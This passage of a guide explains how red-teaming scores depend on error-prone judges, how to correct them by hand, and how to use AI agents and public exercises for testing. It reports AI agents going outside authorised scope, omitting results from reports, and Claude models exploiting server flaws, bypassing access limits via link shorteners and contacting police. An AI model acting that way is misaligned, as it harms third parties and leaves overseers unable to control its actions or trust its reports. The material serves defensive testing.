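Each x is an attack, each y is the system's reply, n is the number of attempts, and J is the judge, which gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) defines the score this way to make clear that it depends on the judge as well as the model. Using a different judge on the same attacks and replies may change the score, even though the system's security hasn't changed.

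The size of the change depends on how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Let r be the true success rate, c the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the score will on average be:

reported rate = c × r + f × (1 − r)

Most attacks on a reasonably secure system fail, so even a modest false positive rate f can produce more false flags than real successes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of tools for AI-driven security testing, estimates that the simple judges in most scanners catch about 90% of successes and wrongly flag about 30% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a judge will flag 45 of the successes and 285 of the 950 failures. The scan will report a 33% success rate when the true rate is 5%, and about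 six in seven of the flags will be false. These error rates are rough estimates, but better judges have the same problem when real successes are rare enough.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Judges sometimes disagree because they define success differently. In the shop's first scan, the success rate is 2% if a promised refund counts as a success and 1.3% if only a request to the payment service counts.

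In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They also had eight judges label the same 1,040 replies from two language models under attack. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One of the researchers labelled the same replies by hand and got 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

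Some of the judges counted any reply that didn't refuse as a successful attack, while others counted only replies that clearly did what the attacker asked. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

### How judges go wrong

A keyword judge searches the reply for specific words or patterns. It may look for phrases that suggest a refusal and count every other reply as a successful attack, or look for a marker that the attack told the model to include. Keyword judges are fast and cheap, and anyone can read their rules, but they ignore context. *Agentic Security* describes a report of many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

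Judges also miss attacks that succeeded. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that said it was willing to produce unethical content. The judge's rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it recorded the attack as a failure. Another judge looked for a character's name followed by a colon, and missed a success because the model left out the colon.

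A model judge is a language model that reads the attack and the reply and decides whether the attack worked. It can usually recognise a refusal in any wording, but it may misapply its instructions. In another example from Brokman and colleagues, the target refused and then answered anyway. The judge identified the harmful answer but counted any refusal as a failed attack.

Model judges also make mistakes when the evidence they need is outside the conversation. *LLM as a Judge*, by Burton, Shala and Das, describes tests at the security company Trend Micro in which a model recommended a Python package that didn't exist. An attacker could publish malicious software under the invented name. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, missed the mistake, so the researchers began looking up each package in the official registry. A similar judge failed to recognise leaked standing instructions until the researchers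 gave it the originals to compare. Likewise, a judge can't determine whether the shop owes a customer a refund without the order and the refund rules.

The target's reply can also act as a prompt injection against the scanner's judge. In one of Burton and colleagues' tests, the target decoded a disguised attack and repeated it, and the judge then played the role described in the attack instead of giving a verdict.

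*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which gives the most pessimistic evidence on model judges, compared four of them with human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss. But another automatic judge had already flagged every reply in the study as harmful, so the harmless ones were unusually easy to misjudge. The four judges would probably do much better on a whole scan, where most replies may be plain refusals. The study also found that judges were sometimes wrong even when almost all of them agreed, so a second judge's agreement is only weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

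Attacks on agents are easier to judge if success means a specific action. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), an attack didn't count as a success if the agent merely read the malicious text. People checked two judges' verdicts against records of what the agents had done, and agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of the other's. All the errors they found were false alarms, but they checked only a sample, so the judges may have missed successful attacks elsewhere.

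### How much the judge matters in garak

Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack from garak 0.13.2 against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. Two judges labelled each reply. One was garak's default for that attack, usually a keyword judge, and the other was Grok-4.1, a language model from xAI, with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Their labels differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

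To find out which judge was more accurate in those 22 categories, the researchers had a third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, label the replies without seeing the earlier verdicts, and they treated its labels as correct. Garak's own judges matched those labels 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. In one category, garak's judge matched GPT-5.2 on only 2% of replies. Random mistakes wouldn't produce agreement that low, so the two were probably using almost opposite definitions of success.

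The study's main weakness is that its reference labels came mostly from another language model, GPT-5.2, which may make the same mistakes as Grok-4.1. One researcher labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. If GPT-5.2 was wrong about the other 7%, and all those errors favoured Grok-4.1, the real accuracies would be about 82% for Grok-4.1 and 79% for garak's judges. So Grok-4.1 was probably better overall, but perhaps by much less than 17 points.

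Garak's own judge was more accurate than its replacement in four of the 22 categories, and replacing 17 of garak's judges gave slightly better results than replacing them all. Replacing only the few worst judges raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan.

The researchers also calculated that a category's score could shift by up to 33 percentage points either way, depending on the judge. This is closer to a worst case than a typical error, because they based it on how often Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the score.

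Unreliable judges are an old problem. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues tested garak, PyRIT and two other scanners and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. Garak's judges had an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. The study used a much older version of garak, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

garak's makers now publish error rates for some of its judges. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how they test judges on labelled replies and record each one's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of real successes that it catches). These figures matter for reading the confidence interval, the range that garak prints beside a score. According to garak's *Reporting*, the interval allows for a judge's mistakes only if its error rates are available. Otherwise garak assumes that the judge is perfect, and the range may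 be much too narrow.

### Correcting a score by hand

Someone with no machine learning expertise can estimate a judge's errors by reading replies. As an invented example, suppose a new scan of the shop's chatbot makes 200 attempts and the judge flags 30 as successes, a rate of 15%. A member of the returns team reads all 30 and finds that only 12 are real successes. Most of the others are polite refusals that repeat the customer's request for a refund.

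It would be tempting to stop there and report 12 out of 200, or 6%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects scores in much this way, by multiplying them by the judge's precision. But this ignores the successes that the judge missed. So the checker also reads a random 50 of the 170 unflagged replies, and finds two more successes. If the rest of the 170 are similar, the total is:

12 + 170 × 2/50 = 18.8 successes, or 9.4% of 200

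The 9.4% estimate is uncertain because it relies heavily on two replies. Finding two misses in 50 is consistent with a miss rate from about 0.5% to 14%, which gives a success rate of roughly 6% to 18%. The bottom of that range is slightly too low, since the checker has already confirmed 14 successes, or 7%. The original 15% is within the range, so the check hasn't shown that the scanner's total was wrong, even though most of its flags were wrong.

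Reading more replies makes the estimate more precise. If the checker read 100 of the unflagged replies and found four successes, the estimate would still be 9.4%, but the range would narrow to about 7% to 14%. With only 200 replies, it may be simplest to read them all. Sampling is more useful when there are thousands. The sample has to be random, because the first 50 replies in the file may all come from the same kind of attack.

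A second judge can help find more mistakes. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 replies, but those 112 included 39 of the 48 successes the researcher had found by hand. A checker who is short of time could read the disputed replies first. These shouldn't count as part of the random sample, because they contain far more successes than the rest.

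The shop can also use what it has learned to correct later scans. The judge caught 12 of an estimated 18.8 successes, so c is about 64%. It wrongly flagged 18 of the other 181 replies, so f is about 10%. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

If the next scan reports 20%, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.64 − 0.10), or about 19%. A reported rate of 8% would give a negative corrected rate, which is impossible and would suggest chance variation or a change in the judge's error rates.

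*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted scope, uses an equivalent correction but treats the result as a secondary check. The shop should do the same, because it estimates c from very few successes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that even with 100 known successes, an estimated catch rate of about 85% would have a margin of error of plus or minus 8.5 points.

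The human checker also makes mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes affect the estimates of the judge's error rates, and therefore the corrected score. The right checker depends on what the reply is about. Wan and colleagues note from their own labelling that a person who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

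### What a clean scan means

If the scan instead makes 100 attempts and a person who reads all the replies finds no successes, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). When a scan finds no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, so lowering it to 0.3% takes about 1,000 attempts without a success.

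That calculation assumes nobody missed a success. If the shop relied on its judge alone, and the judge caught only 64% of successes, the limit would rise from 3% to nearly 5%.

It also assumes the attempts are independent. Five replies to each of 20 prompts make 100 replies, but if each prompt either always works or never does, the scan has made only 20 independent attempts, and the limit is about 14%.

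Even a low rate can be a serious problem, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. garak therefore also reports hit@k, which estimates how often at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds. In garak's example, the attack works in exactly one of the five replies to each prompt, so hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%.

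Repeating an attack raises the chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 tries against a perfectly secure system have a 63% chance of producing at least one reply that is wrongly counted as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries many slight variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

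Some scans look clean because the attacks weren't properly tested. According to *Agentic Security*, many scanners count an attack as failed if the connection breaks or the model's supplier blocks the reply. This can hide serious flaws, since a supplier is more likely to block a reply when the attack is working. The scanner garak excludes replies it can't score from the total and counts them separately. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, a guide to another testing tool, gives an example in which three of five attacks succeed and the tool excludes a sixth because of an error. The tool reports a 60% success rate, but the true rate is 50% if the sixth attack would have failed and 67% if it would have succeeded.

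The limit applies only to the kinds of attack the scan tried, however many attempts it made. Even if none of 1,000 typed messages succeeds, an instruction in a gift message still might. An attacker can also read the chatbot's refusals and invent a new attack in response, which a scan with a fixed list of prompts can't do.

### When two scores can be compared

The shop will probably want to compare its score with last month's, or with another model's. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if the scores estimate quantities worth comparing and each score is a valid measurement of its quantity.

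Published research sometimes fails the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method got 392 tries at each request and the older one got only one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

They also tested how often repeating a request works without any jailbreak. They sent a model each plain request 50 times, with a setting that made its replies more varied, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

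The second condition fails if the test requests aren't harmful. In the same earlier study, one of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request isn't dangerous, but it still raises the model's attack success rate.

It also fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. One system scores 46% because the judge misses many successes, and the other scores 60% because it raises many false alarms. Something similar happened in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. One judge's attack success rates were 4.4% for Meta's Llama-2 and 1.9% for its successor, Llama-3, although that gap could be due to chance. Another judge reversed the order, with 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3.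 The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

To compare scans from before and after a fix, the shop should keep the attacks, the number of tries, the judge and any written instructions to testers the same. Someone should then check a sample of replies from both scans, because the fix may change how the chatbot words its refusals. If the new refusals repeat more of the customer's message, a keyword judge may flag more of them and make a good fix look like a failure.

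garak also compares a system's score with those of a set of recent models. garak's *Calibration* warns that a system can do well in this comparison and still have a poor absolute score, if the other models did badly too. The shop should therefore give more weight to the absolute score. A single confirmed refund is worth fixing whatever either score is.

### A short checking procedure

1. Before the scan, write down what counts as a success. Where possible, make it something that a person can check outside the conversation, such as a refund request in the payment records.
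2. Find out which judge the scanner uses for each attack, and record its version, its instructions, any cutoff and any published error rates.
3. After the scan, count the attempts that produced no usable reply. Run them again or report them separately.
4. Read every flagged reply, or a random sample if there are hundreds.
5. Read at least 50 randomly chosen unflagged replies, even if the scan looks clean.
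6. Ask a second person to label some of the same replies without seeing the first person's answers. If they often disagree, make the definition of success clearer and label the replies again.
7. Report the original score, the corrected estimate and its range, along with the number of prompts and the number of tries for each.
8. If a decision depends on a difference smaller than that range, read more replies first. Ask a statistician or a machine learning specialist for help if the range is still too wide, or if nobody on the team can tell whether the replies are harmful.

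## Using an AI assistant for the technical work

For the shop's first scan, a developer had to write a settings file, choose from 190 probes and interpret the output. An AI agent can now do much of this from a request in plain English. Experienced security testers find far more flaws with such an agent, but they also overstep their permission far more often. There is much less evidence about people without that experience.

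### From a goal to a report

With the agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built at the red-teaming company Dreadnode, the user types a goal into a text window, for example to find out whether a model will write a program that steals passwords. The agent then takes four steps:

1. It chooses an attack method and writes a Python script. The script names the target, the number of attempts, a model that writes the attack messages and a model that judges the replies.
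2. It runs the script and records every message, reply and score.
3. It reads the output and works out the attack success rate and the most successful attacks.
4. It files each result as a finding, with a severity rating, the attack and reply as evidence, and the matching entries in OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS.

The agent can draw on more than 45 attack methods, 450 "transforms" and 130 "scorers". A transform rewrites a message, for instance by translating or encoding it, and a scorer judges the results. The agent remembers the target and the goal, so the user can follow up with "try a different attack". It also suggests methods if the user doesn't know which to pick. If a model resists single messages, the agent proposes attacks that build up over a conversation.

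The user still has to trust the agent's choices. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can misread a goal or pick a weak attack, and they did not compare its choices with an expert's. An expert would probably notice a poor choice and redirect the agent, but a beginner might take the resulting low score as a sign that the system is secure. The user can check for this by planting a known flaw in the test copy and seeing whether the agent finds it.

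### What lies behind "weeks to hours"

Dheekonda and colleagues tried the agent on Llama Scout, a model from Meta. They gave the agent 68 goals, all involving harmful or biased content. It used three attack methods, with four transforms or none, and carried out 674 attacks in about three hours without anyone writing code. They reported an attack success rate of about 85%.

That figure is the number of findings (573) divided by the number of attacks. But the attacks produced 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Since only 421 attacks succeeded even partially, at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. Exactly 152 findings have a "low" severity rating, which suggests that Dreadnode's software counts a refusal as a finding if the judge gives it a few points. Counting only full jailbreaks lowers the success rate to about 60%. That is still a bad result for Llama Scout,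 but someone who read only the headline would think it was worse than it was.

The judge may have made mistakes too. The same model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and Dheekonda and colleagues do not report checking its verdicts against human labels. They warn that model judges can exaggerate severity. Their software lets a person correct a verdict and then recalculates the totals, so a user could apply the checking procedure for scanners here.

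According to the paper's subtitle, the agent cuts red teaming "from weeks to hours". The test with the agent did take hours, but nobody ran the same test by hand to check whether it would take weeks. Dheekonda and colleagues say, based on experience at their company, Dreadnode, that a comprehensive test with the agent takes days. They also have an interest in the agent looking fast, since using it requires access to Dreadnode's platform. The agent plausibly saves most of the time that testers spend writing code. But the researchers report no test with people who aren't red-teaming specialists, even though they recommend the agent for such people, so it is still unknown whether a beginner would get a trustworthy result in an afternoon.

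### Experienced testers with and without an assistant

The best evidence comes from conventional security. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which testers break into computer networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. It first surveyed 167 people who had done this work, 95% of whom had used a language model for it in the past year. Three-quarters of those users checked the model's output substantially before acting on it. Even if a model could do the whole job, 85% of all respondents would keep a person involved, most often to control risk.

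Respondents who gave the model more freedom were more likely to report that it strayed outside the scope or safety limits. Of the 60 who usually set a goal and let the model plan the steps, 26 listed this among their most frequent problems, compared with one of the 18 who used it for small pieces of help. Almost all the responses came from mainland China, and people volunteered through security communities, so other testers may have different habits.

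Yu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 40 testers. They paired the testers mainly by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair who could use an assistant, the programming agent Claude Code running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same network, knowing only one address and the scope of the test. The network had an outer zone that anyone could reach and three internal zones behind a firewall. Experts checked every claim in the testers' reports and scored the valid ones by severity.

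| Result | With an assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per person, mean (median) | 15.3 (14) | 5.6 (2) |
| High or critical findings per person, mean | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Systems with at least one finding per person, mean | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| People with findings on internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Severity score, mean | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Best individual score | 135 | 158 |
| People who acted outside the scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
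| Actions outside the scope, total | 505 | 8 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the assistant had both more findings and a higher score. The extra model use cost roughly $7.50 per tester, about 5% of what they earned.

Yet the best score came from someone working without the assistant. The unassisted group also found 16 flaws that nobody in the other group found, 11 of them high or critical. Part of the reason may be that the assistant led people to try the same approach. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached internal systems, 12 got in through the same application. Two unassisted testers got in through the network's gateway, which no assisted tester did. An organisation that gives all its testers the same assistant may therefore lose some of the variety that makes a group of testers useful.

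The assistant also made more work for the people checking the reports. Testers who used it submitted 411 claims, and the experts rejected 25.5% of them. Testers without it submitted 139, of which the experts rejected about 19%, judging from the totals. The assisted reports were only somewhat less accurate, but they contained about three times as many claims to check. In one assisted report, a tester named the wrong machine as the source of some stolen passwords. In another case, the assistant described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in.

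The actions outside the scope are more worrying. Four people accounted for 87% of them, but the problem was common even without those four. Some of the gap may exist because most unassisted testers never got far enough to come across other networks. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Yu and colleagues ran the assistant once with no human tester, it made 73 attempts outside the scope without getting past the outer zone.

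Records of individual sessions show how this happened. One tester asked the assistant to check the connection to two permitted networks. It also found and tested a third. Another tester picked a suggestion from the assistant's list, apparently without realising that the network was off limits. The assistant took the choice as permission and continued even after noting that the network was not in the original scope. A third assistant refused to test forbidden networks, then tested them later in the same session.

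All 40 testers had hands-on experience of penetration testing, and the targets were websites, databases and ordinary Windows and Linux machines. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an assistant could help the shop's security analyst test the computers around the chatbot, but it provides little evidence about whether one could help a pharmacist test the chatbot itself. It also covered only one network and one assistant. Yu and colleagues picked that assistant partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing for safety reasons, which suggests that some others would do so more often. A beginner whose assistant refuses a task should ask the supplier about authorised access rather than try to persuade the assistant.

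### When the user lacks the skills

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) did study non-specialists, but they were recognising attacks rather than carrying them out. In one task, 34 people from various fields decided whether emails were phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). In the other, 24 people with a computer science background, none of them professional analysts, decided whether samples of network traffic showed an intrusion. A few people did both tasks, so the total of 58 counts them twice.

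Everyone judged some items alone and others with a language model they could question. The table shows the share of real attacks they caught and the share of their alarms that were right.

| Task and measure | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: attacks caught | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing: alarms that were right | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Intrusion: attacks caught | 50% | 59% | 75% |
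| Intrusion: alarms that were right | 100% | 73% | 78% |

People did better with the model on every measure. They improved most at catching intrusions, the less familiar task, where people and the model together caught more attacks than either did alone.

An AI assistant can mislead beginners because they have little besides its tone to go on. In the phishing task, the odds that someone followed the model's advice were almost five times as high when the advice sounded definite. Across both tasks, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice in 28 cases, but in 8 cases they gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. In another 14 cases they ignored correct advice and kept their wrong answer, often because the model had sounded unsure. One non-expert participant said that "AI convinced me to change my mind (easily)".

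As a simple precaution, testers can write down their own answer before asking the assistant, then ask a neutral question. "Is this reply a leak or a refusal?" is less likely to prompt mere agreement than "This is a leak, isn't it?" In pilot tests, Tariq and colleagues found that overly agreeable models biased participants' decisions, so they instructed the final versions to reason independently.

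The study has several limitations. It used Llama2-7B and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models. A newer model would probably give better advice, but its mistakes might also be harder to spot. Each person judged only six emails or four traffic samples, so a few answers could shift the percentages. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first and with the model second, so practice could explain part of the study's largest gain. Tariq and colleagues varied the order in the phishing task, where the gain was smaller. Many participants also had PhDs, so they weren't typical members of the public.

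### Rules for letting an assistant attack a system

An assistant that can run commands can harm strangers as well as mislead its user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took when they should not have. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

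Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but in one test the model contacted the police. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. If a company that builds these models can't rely on instructions to keep them within bounds, a small shop can't either.

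#### Isolate the target, then test the isolation

The assistant should work on a separate computer that can reach only the test copy of the chatbot and the company that runs the assistant's own model. A list of permitted addresses is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it is easy to overlook an address that should be forbidden, such as a link-shortening service. The computer should hold no real passwords, customer records or email accounts, especially because the chatbot's replies could contain a prompt injection aimed at the assistant.

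Somebody should then check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped with the testing. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Before the shop's assistant starts, the developer can try to open a news site and the live shop from its computer, and both attempts should fail.

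A successful trial run does not replace this check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test, in which the institute had deliberately left internet access on. Someone who watched one of the 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had a 79% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

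#### Write the scope down and make the network enforce it

The assistant needs the same written scope as a human tester, plus a rule that no later message can add a target. To change the scope, the owner has to edit the document and the developer has to update the network settings to match. If a tester accidentally clicks on a forbidden suggestion, those settings will block it and the tester will get an error message.

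Yu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their experiment, in which every assisted tester gave the assistant the scope at the start, but 15 of the 20 still went beyond it. They recommend checking each of the assistant's actions against a list of authorised targets, or restricting its network access.

#### Ask before risky actions

To avoid approval fatigue, the assistant should ask only about actions that could do damage. The shop could sort the likely actions in advance:

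| What the assistant wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Send a message to the test chatbot, within the budget | Go ahead |
| Read the test copy's logs and fake orders | Go ahead |
| Install software, or change the test copy's settings | Ask the developer |
| Use a password or key that it has found | Ask the security analyst |
| Delete anything, or start an attack meant to overload the test copy | Ask the developer |
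| Contact any other address, including the live shop | Never; the network blocks it |

The person who approves an action has to understand it. A member of the returns team can reasonably approve another round of fake refund requests, but shouldn't approve a command they can't read. If the assistant's explanation doesn't make clear what the action targets and the worst that could happen, they should refuse until someone has asked the developer.

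Large companies can partly automate this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This order is worth copying even without such a program, because an alert that arrives after the assistant has submitted a form is too late to stop it.

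#### Require evidence for every finding

Each finding should include the exact message, the unedited reply, the time, the account, the target's address and any matching entry in the fake payment service's records. Someone should then repeat the attack in a new conversation without the assistant's help. If it still fails after several tries, the finding remains unconfirmed, even if the report is convincing.

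The assistant should save this evidence as it works. The 20 assisted testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues produced 2,250 files, and the proof of a single finding was often spread across several of them. Assistants also left results out of their reports after long sessions. Two testers noticed this and told the assistant to reread its notes, where it found more results. Testers should therefore ask for a list of everything the assistant tried, including the failures, and compare it with the log. If they skip these checks, whoever receives the report has to do them, and some software projects already get large numbers of AI-written reports.

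### What people add as attacks become automatic

On some tasks, programs already attack AI systems much better than people do. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. Training rewarded GPT-Red each time it caused a real failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and rewarded the models it attacked for resisting and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

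OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on indirect prompt injection scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Against the company's GPT-5.1 model, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI does not say how many attempts or how much time each side had. Extra attempts alone can raise a success rate a lot, but the conditions would have to be very unequal to explain a gap this large.

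Earlier evidence also favors automation. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mulla and colleagues in which 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Two of the study's researchers also built Dreadnode's agent. This comparison, too, may be unfair to manual testing if more skilled participants were more likely to automate.

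In the penetration-testing experiment, the assistant working alone did less well. It produced 22 valid findings, more than most of the human testers, but never reached an internal system because it kept working on one application in the outer zone. A tester in the same position told the assistant to drop that application and try another, and then got inside. Two other testers' assistants told them there was nothing left to try. One tester accepted this and stopped, while the other told the assistant to keep looking, and it broke into the internal network.

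Automation may be strongest where someone has already defined the problem, which would explain these results. In OpenAI's scenarios, people had decided what the attacker could control and what counted as success, while the penetration testers had to decide which leads to pursue. Even in GPT-Red's most realistic test, someone who knew how a shop loses money first had to choose the aims. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI-run vending machine in its office with three aims: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three on the real machine.

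The choice of goal also affects how an automated attacker learns. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) note that a model trained against a general content filter might learn only to make its target swear, even if the filter detects many other harms. They instead trained a small model to work from goals written in plain language, and it got better at attacking even when given goals it had not seen in training. As such attackers become more common, a precise description of what must never happen becomes more useful, and a recruiter or a returns clerk can often write a better one than a machine learning engineer.

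Padmakumar and colleagues say human testers are creative and try things that real users are likely to type. The claim about creativity looks weaker now, since OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of prompt injection. The advantage of knowing real users seems more likely to last. The shop's returns team has heard customers say that a parcel arrived empty, and knows which version of the story usually works on new staff. The team can give the assistant ten such stories and have it produce 200 variations overnight. In the morning, someone from the team should read the chatbot's replies, because whether it was generous or was cheated depends on the shop's rules.

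Volunteers were already unlikely to break the best-defended models by hand, and training models against automated attackers is making it even harder. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure overstates the model's security against other attackers, because the model was trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

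Few organisations can test their own systems this way. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use to keep it away from criminals, so a shop has to use public tools. If nobody has tested a system, an hour of careful testing by someone who knows the business is still a good start, with or without an assistant.

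## Running a red-teaming exercise open to the public

In a public red-teaming exercise, an organiser invites people to attack an AI system under agreed rules, usually for a few hours or weeks, and judges check the results. The organiser must choose a question, get the developer's agreement, recruit participants, write their instructions, collect the attempts, judge them and report back. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to repair. For example, if nobody counts the failed attempts, nobody can later work out how often the attacks succeeded.

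### Choosing a question

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON in August 2023. The organisers reported in a press release that 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, Business Wire). Participants attacked the models with words instead of code (Michigan Public, 2023). In two and a half days they produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, from hacking to human rights, according to the organisers' summary (*Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, OODA Loop, 2024).

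A question this broad can show where a whole generation of models tends to go wrong, but it leaves less testing for each model and topic. With eight models and 21 topics, each combination had only about 100 conversations on average. The results can also be interpreted in very different ways. CyberScoop reported that the event revealed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, while ITPro Today concluded from the organisers' later analysis that it was rather hard to trick the chatbots into breaking their own rules and very easy to get wrong facts from them.

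In 2024 the DEF CON organisers asked participants to find behaviour in one model, OLMo, that fell outside the purpose and limits described in its documentation. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports in two days. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for best single submission, compares this documentation to the nutrition label on food. Participants only had to show that the documentation was wrong or incomplete, even if the model's answer wasn't dangerous. Under this rule, a model will appear to have few flaws if its developer promises little, so the organisers deliberately wrote unachievable claims for OLMo.

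An organiser can also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects, as NIST did in a pilot in autumn 2024. Participants tried to get a television guide to reveal plot endings, a meal planner to suggest food the user couldn't eat, and a travel adviser to state falsehoods confidently. NIST (2025) explains that the plot endings stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. Almost anyone can recognise a spoiler, and nobody has to handle a real secret. But developers put much more effort into training models to protect dangerous information than to protect plot endings, so the results are better evidence of whether an application follows its owner's rules than of how dangerous it is. NIST also counted it as a failure if an application withheld information it was allowed to give, so an application couldn't do well by refusing everything.

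The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's government agency for digital industries, IMDA, describes an exercise in which participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in English and in their own languages. They were told to behave like normal users instead of attackers. One tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes that an outsider might not have noticed.

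| Exercise | Participants | What they looked for | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | Failures on 21 topics in eight models | 2,702 submissions |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | Behaviour outside one model's documentation | 200 flaw reports |
| NIST pilot, 2024 | 457 enrolled | Spoilers, unsuitable meals, false travel information | Risk scores for unnamed applications |
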